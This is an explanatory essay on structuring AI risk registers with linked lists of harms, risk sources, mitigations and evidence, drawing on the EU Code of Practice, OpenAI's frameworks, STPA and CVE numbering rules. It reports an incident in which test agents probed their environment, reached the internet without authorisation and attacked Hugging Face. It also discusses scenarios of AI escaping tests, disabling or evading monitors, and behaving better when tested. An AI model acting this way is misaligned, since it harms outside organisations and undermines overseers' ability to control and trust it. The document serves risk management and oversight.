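Open-ended testing looks at what a model does without deciding in advance what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. Attempts to probe the model's environment and severe forms of unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during the run. A review of the same records in June might have found this before the attack. Experts can still be surprised, as Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, described in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised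 me*.

Incident reports are useful because organisations often know more than their registers record. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry calls a risk "unknown" if the institution did not expect it, even if someone inside did. Its investigations are meant to document such risks. The Hugging Face case fits this definition. In late May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A register with a simple route for reporting odd behaviour might have had a row for it by June. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

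Outside investigators can also find what insiders overlook, if they have enough access. METR has asked to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. Developers may hesitate to invite such scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues say their awareness of this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

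General safeguards such as monitoring and isolation can stop an action that no entry describes. A developer that attaches safeguards only to listed risks loses this protection. OpenAI's monitors would apparently have flagged the agents even though nobody had written a scenario about a message board. But the tests ran without monitors, largely because the company applied its strongest safeguards to the uses it considered most dangerous.

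A developer can also measure how often its register misses incidents by recording, for each incident, whether an entry already covered it. If, for example, no entry covered four of 20 incidents, the register probably misses about a fifth of similar incidents. The estimate would not extend to catastrophes, because none of the 20 incidents would have been one.

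## Linking entries of different kinds in one register

A developer can keep separate lists of harms, scenarios, risk sources and mitigations, connected by references, instead of choosing a single unit of entry. The UK Ministry of Defence's hazard log already does part of this by recording hazards and accidents separately, along with the sequences between them.

The main advantage is that the developer writes each shared item only once. In the register of harms, for example, cyber tests were evidence for both the hospital row and the power grid row. If a new model did better on those tests, someone would have to find and correct both rows. In a linked register, the capability and its test results have one row, and every scenario that depends on them links to it.

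### The lists in the EU's Code of Practice

The fullest public example is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives providers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code contains most of the lists that a linked register needs, although it does not describe a register.

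| List | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Prompts for finding risks |
| Systemic risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any others the provider identifies | The provider assesses and accepts each one |
| Sources | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other conditions | Explain how a risk could arise |
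| Scenarios | Ways in which a systemic risk could materialise | The basis for modelling the risk |
| Tiers | Levels of capability for each systemic risk | Reaching one triggers set mitigations |

The provider first compiles possible risks from the five types, using examples from major accidents to the concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The provider must include the four specified risks whatever this analysis finds. For every risk on the final list, it writes scenarios, runs tests and estimates the probability and severity of harm.

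The Commission acknowledges that the five types overlap. A blackout, for instance, threatens public health, safety and public security. The overlap does no harm as long as the types are only prompts and nobody adds them up.

The list of sources can help a provider think of scenarios it would otherwise miss. It includes colluding with other AI models, interactions between AI systems, weak infrastructure security and the level of human oversight, all of which played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that had gone through the 37 sources one by one, asking what each could do during its own tests, might have written that scenario in advance. This judgement is made in hindsight, however, and the Code does not require a scenario for each source.

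### A risk as the entry and a capability as the trigger

Under the Code, a provider accepts or rejects a systemic risk such as cyber offence, which covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. But the tiers that trigger safeguards must refer to what the model can do, though the provider may add propensities or estimates of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model has not reached. A provider may replace capabilities with other criteria only for risks outside the specified four.

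This combination is sensible because a provider can measure a capability before release and, to some extent, forecast it. The Code requires the provider to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Its weakness is that a change in the outside world, such as hospitals falling behind on security updates, increases the risk without moving the model into a higher tier. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to consider all the information it has gathered when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

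Capability tiers fit loss of control less well, because much of that risk comes from what a model tends to do. Providers may also include propensities in their tiers, and those that do will have a better trigger than those that use capabilities alone.

The provider must also explain how it decides whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal what the model can do, and mitigations that people get round. But the Code gives no method for combining the separate risks, and providers may express their estimates in words, which can't be added up. The risks can also overlap, since an agent that hacks its way out of a test arguably belongs under both cyber offence and loss of control.

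A provider could solve most of this by adding up scenarios instead of risks. Each scenario would appear once and be linked to every systemic risk it belongs to. The Code allows this but does not require it. It does not even require providers to keep their records of risk processes and key decisions in one place, as long as they can compile them when the EU's AI Office asks.

### OpenAI's two documents

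OpenAI now describes overlapping risks in two documents. It sorts its Preparedness Framework by capability and its *Frontier Governance Framework* by the Code's four risks. The table's matching of the two is an interpretation, because OpenAI does not match their levels in the governance framework.

| Risk in the governance framework | Nearest categories in the Preparedness Framework | Change between the two |
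|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Tier 2 closely follows High, and Tier 3 closely follows Critical |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological (research only) | The same for biology and chemistry; no separate tier for nuclear or radiological |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards (all research only) | Five categories share one scale |
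| Harmful manipulation | None | No published tiers |

Even the cyber row needs care, because Tier 2 refers to a model that gives substantial help to *small organisations*, and the High threshold does not include that phrase. Read strictly, Tier 2 would leave out the state-linked group in case B. The size of the harm also differs. The governance framework adopts the thresholds in California's law, which are far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but it uses nearly the same capability thresholds for both, and it is hard to see why one threshold should suit harms of such different sizes.

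Case C is the hardest to translate. In the Preparedness Framework it belongs under cybersecurity, with extra safeguards against a misaligned model. In the governance framework it fits best under loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. The loss of control tiers mostly grade autonomy and stealth, while the cyber offence tiers cover the hacking skill that makes the escape dangerous. A reader who looks up only one of the two risks will therefore miss part of the case.

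Published test results use the capability version. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI rated new releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Readers have to compare the wording to find out which regulatory tier these models are in. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has published no tiers to compare. The Code requires capability tiers for this risk, and the governance framework is only a public summary, so OpenAI may have tiers that it has not published.

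A linked register would avoid most of this work. OpenAI could write the cyber threshold once and have both documents refer to it, with a note on the size of harm each one covers. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and without a linked register it will have to change the same wording in two places.

### Mitigations that several risks share

Mitigations also repeat across risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that follows the Code, written as if by an imaginary developer, and METR does not present it as ideal. It lists the same requirement to protect the model's weights from most malicious attackers under cyber offence, CBRN and the automation of AI research. Identity checks and user monitoring appear in nearly the same words under cyber offence and CBRN.

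Both risks also require refusals, but at different strengths. For cyber offence, METR's imaginary developer promises a "best-effort" attempt to train the model to refuse and to filter harmful outputs. For chemical and biological weapons, the model must refuse robustly, and thousands of hours of expert attacks must fail to find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across the board. A register that pointed both risks to one row called "refusals and filters" would lose this difference, so each reference has to state how strong the mitigation must be for that risk.

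### Deriving the lists in order

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method that safety engineers use in fields such as aviation, rail and car-making. It produces linked lists as a matter of course, because each item refers back to the one that led to it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. The analysts list losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
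2. They map the controls: which people, programs and models give commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they look for ways it could cause a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. They write loss scenarios that explain why each unsafe control action might happen.

Under ISO's definition, a pathogen is a hazard, but in STPA the hazard would be something like a pathogen outside its container. A developer can negate each STPA hazard to get a safety requirement, in this case that the pathogen must stay inside its container.

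Case C shows how the third step works. The loss is that an outside company loses data and service, and the hazard is that test agents can reach computers outside the test. One command is for staff to stop the run. Analysts using STPA ask the same four questions about every command, and the answers here are illustrative.

| Question | Answer for "staff stop the run" |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agents carry on after they get out, because nobody is watching |
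| What if giving it causes harm? | Staff wipe the machines and lose the logs that would show which company to warn |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | An engineer notices odd traffic but waits a day for a manager's approval |
| What if it lasts too long or too short a time? | Staff restart the run before anyone has closed the route to the internet |

An entry that named "monitoring of agents" as its mitigation could be accurate and still leave out all four. The delay for approval, for example, needs a rule about who may stop a run, and testing the model would not reveal that need.

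Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The analysis began with six losses and 18 hazards. It linked one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, to four of the losses. A register that listed hazards separately under each loss would describe that hazard four times.

The analysis found causes that the safety argument had not spelled out, several of which had little to do with the model. Managers might put off a shutdown because the research was urgent, and security staff might lack the authority to insist. The company could then lose its code even if all the technical safeguards worked as designed. A safeguard might also fail without anyone noticing because nobody had arranged to check that it worked.

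This evidence is weaker than it may look. The earlier safety argument was only a sketch and was not presented as complete, so finding gaps in it was not difficult. Mylius explored just four unsafe control actions in detail, studied one situation and did not use a real company's system. Mylius also did not compare STPA with another systematic method, and accepts that one might have found much the same causes. The better argument for STPA is that it records how each scenario connects to a loss, so a developer can see what to revisit when the system changes.

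STPA does not produce probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may suit frontier AI better anyway, because data are sparse and some possible disasters have no precedent. A developer that wants a total would still have to estimate how often each scenario happens.

### When to split an entry and when to merge

A linked register still needs a rule for deciding what counts as one item. Meta, for example, lists two scenarios in which people lose the ability to monitor an AI system. In one, the AI disables or corrupts the monitors, and in the other it adapts its behaviour to evade them. Meta keeps them separate because they require different capabilities and mitigations. Sabotage takes the technical skill to interfere with the monitoring system, while evasion takes the ability to look compliant.

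Both scenarios also require the AI to know that something is monitoring it. Meta describes this capability once, under sabotage, and refers back to it under evasion, which makes this a linked register on a very small scale.

METR's template splits loss of control for a similar reason. One tier covers a model that can do AI research, and another covers a model that can sabotage a developer's safety-critical work. METR explains that the capabilities may differ. The mitigations also differ, because the developer has to tell governments and the public about a model's research skills, whereas sabotage calls for narrow permissions and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

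The most developed rules come from software security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly known software flaws identification numbers, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Its current rules, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They count flaws mainly by whether people can fix them independently:

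- Two flaws should have separate numbers if each can be fixed on its own.
- If the organisation assigning the numbers is unsure about this, it should use one number.
- Conditions that depend on each other count as one flaw. An example is a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow does.
- Products that are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code must share one number. If they do not share code, or nobody is sure, they should have separate numbers.

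Under these rules, cases A and C should have separate rows, because banning criminals' accounts does nothing to stop an agent escaping from a test. The hacking capability should have one row however many scenarios depend on it, like faulty code that several products share. Deceiving overseers and deceiving the public, which the Code places under different risks, should also have separate rows, since a mitigation for one may do nothing for the other.

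The comparison is limited because a software patch often removes a flaw completely, whereas refusal training only makes misuse harder. Refusals help in both case A and case B, but probably less in B, where the attackers are more patient. A workable rule for an AI register, which does not come from any of these sources, is to split a scenario when an important mitigation works only on one part of it, or works much better on that part than on the rest.

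The CVE rule of assigning one number in cases of doubt seems wrong for scenarios. The rule is meant to avoid duplicate numbers, which confuse people. In a risk register, merging two scenarios by mistake can lead the developer to credit a filter with reducing a risk it doesn't affect. Splitting one scenario by mistake mostly adds work, provided that the developer sets its limit on the total and not on each row. The CVE rule makes more sense for risk sources, because two rows for the same capability will soon hold different test results.

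Rules for merging and splitting entries also matter. When a CVE Program member merges two published records, it must reject the redundant one and explain why, so the old number stays on record. To choose which one to keep, it should consider when each was published and how widely people use it. When it splits a record, it assigns new numbers as necessary.

### Identifiers for AI hazards

References between entries need unique labels, and Meta's labels are not unique. Under cybersecurity, "TS.1.1" is a ransomware attack; under weapons, it is a small group acquiring the skills for chemical or biological work; and under loss of control, it is AI development outpacing evaluation. The headings make the meaning clear within Meta's document, but a reference from anywhere else would be ambiguous.

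*Blueprints of Trust* proposes identifiers for AI safety hazards, modelled on CVE numbers. Each consists of the letters ASH, the year of discovery and a running number, as in ASH-2025-0023. Under the proposal, a central body would ideally manage them. Since none exists, AI developers would assign their own, though the paper warns that this could quickly lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. A prefix for each developer would reduce the overlap, but two developers could still give different numbers to the same problem.

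The proposal gives an invented example in which users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team decides this is a new variant of a known hazard and gives it its own number, ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a separate safety model more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and instruct the chatbot to refer such users to a human professional. The company then publishes a new version of its public system card, which lists the hazard, both changes and the safeguard each change affects.

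Whether the variant needed its own number is debatable. If every new way of disguising a medical question counts as a hazard, the list will keep growing, and most of its entries will share a cause. Similarly, the CVE rules let an organisation use either the old number or a new one when an incomplete fix leaves a weakness behind. An AI register would be more useful with one row for the underlying weakness and the variants listed as evidence that it persists.

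Shared identifiers would help most with problems that affect more than one developer, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. They would help less with a dangerous capability, which each developer has to measure in its own model. Publishing details could also help attackers. *Blueprints of Trust* suggests describing hazards publicly in general terms and sharing the exact methods only with trusted parties.

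### The three cases in a linked register

The illustrative register below uses a letter for each list: H for harms, R for risk sources, M for mitigations and E for evidence.

| List | Items |
|---|---|
| Harms | H1 hospitals cannot treat patients; H2 a region loses electricity; H3 an outside company loses data and service |
| Risk sources | R1 can break into networks; R2 complies with disguised harmful requests; R3 pursues goals past set limits; R4 anyone can open an account; R5 test machines have a route to the internet and nobody is watching; R6 behaves better when it suspects a test |
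| Mitigations | M1 refusals and filters; M2 account monitoring and bans; M3 protection of the weights; M4 isolation of test machines; M5 monitoring of agents; M6 victims' own defences, such as backups |
| Evidence | E1 hacking tests; E2 refusal tests; E3 tests on substation software; E4 containment tests |

The scenarios then consist mostly of references:

| Scenario | Harms | Risk sources | Mitigations | Evidence | Owner |
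|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: criminals hold hospitals to ransom | H1 | R1, R2, R4 | M1, M2, M6 | E1, E2 | Account enforcement team |
| B: a state-linked group causes a blackout | H1, H2 | R1, R2, R4 | M1, M2, M3, M6 | E1, E2, E3 | Security team |
| C: agents escape from a test and break into a company | H3 | R1, R3, R5 | M4, M5 | E1, E4 | Research security team |

R1 appears in all three scenarios but has only one row, which holds the model's capability rating and triggers the safeguards. Each scenario has its own frequency, and the developer adds up only those frequencies. Case B therefore counts once even though it leads to two harms, and the total is still 0.035 events a year, as in the earlier invented example. The filter in M1 cannot lower the frequency of case C, because case C does not refer to it.

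The developer can also follow the links in other directions. Everything that leads to H1 gives the risk to hospitals, and everything that depends on R1 gives the risk from hacking skill. Each figure is correct for its own question, but the two overlap, so adding them together would count some of the risk twice.

R6 refers to E2, E3 and E4, the results that a model could distort by behaving differently in tests. It has no scenario of its own. If the developer finds stronger signs of this behaviour, it can see which results to check again. Linking the entries this way also avoids assigning a frequency to the doubt about those results.

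Links also make gaps within the lists easier to find. A harm that no scenario leads to may be impossible, or nobody may have looked into it. A mitigation with no evidence behind it may not work. In this register, nothing tests M5, the monitoring of agents, although case C relies on it. Looking for missing links cannot reveal a danger that is missing from every list.

### Upkeep, ownership and stale links

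These three scenarios need 29 references, plus three for R6. At the same rate, 50 scenarios would need nearly 500, and someone would have to review many of them each time a new model came out. The European Commission requires providers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something important changes, such as new tools, new uses, a serious incident or a near miss.

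Careful analysis does not have to take an enormous amount of work. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in a service. Google estimated that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the engineers were studying their own company's service, and a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products would be harder to map.

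Software can do some of the upkeep. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes generating much of a system card automatically when engineers build or release a system, and blocking the release if a hazard has no recorded mitigation status. Such a program can check that a reference exists but cannot easily determine whether the mitigation still works against a particular scenario.

Ownership is harder to settle, because a scenario and its mitigations will often have different owners. The account enforcement team in case A depends on refusals, which belong to the team that trains the model. If that team relaxes the refusals because customers complain, it may not know that it has weakened the defence against two scenarios. A scenario's owner should have to approve changes to any mitigation used against it, and should have enough authority to refuse. Otherwise the register would have the weakness Mylius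 described, in which security staff see the danger but cannot insist on a shutdown.

The Code assigns responsibility by level of the organisation and does not name an owner for each item. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates, and may pass parts of them down to managers. A separate executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. That executive would be a natural choice to settle disputes between the owners of linked rows.

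A link can also become wrong without any visible change. Suppose the engineers in case C connect the test machines to a shared internal service. The scenario still refers to M4, isolation of test machines, and the row for M4 still describes the isolation as complete. The Code partly addresses this by requiring each report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A register could attach such a condition to each important link. The condition for M4 could be that the isolation counts only while the test machines share no services with other systems. An engineer who wanted to connect them to a shared service would then have to reopen case C first.
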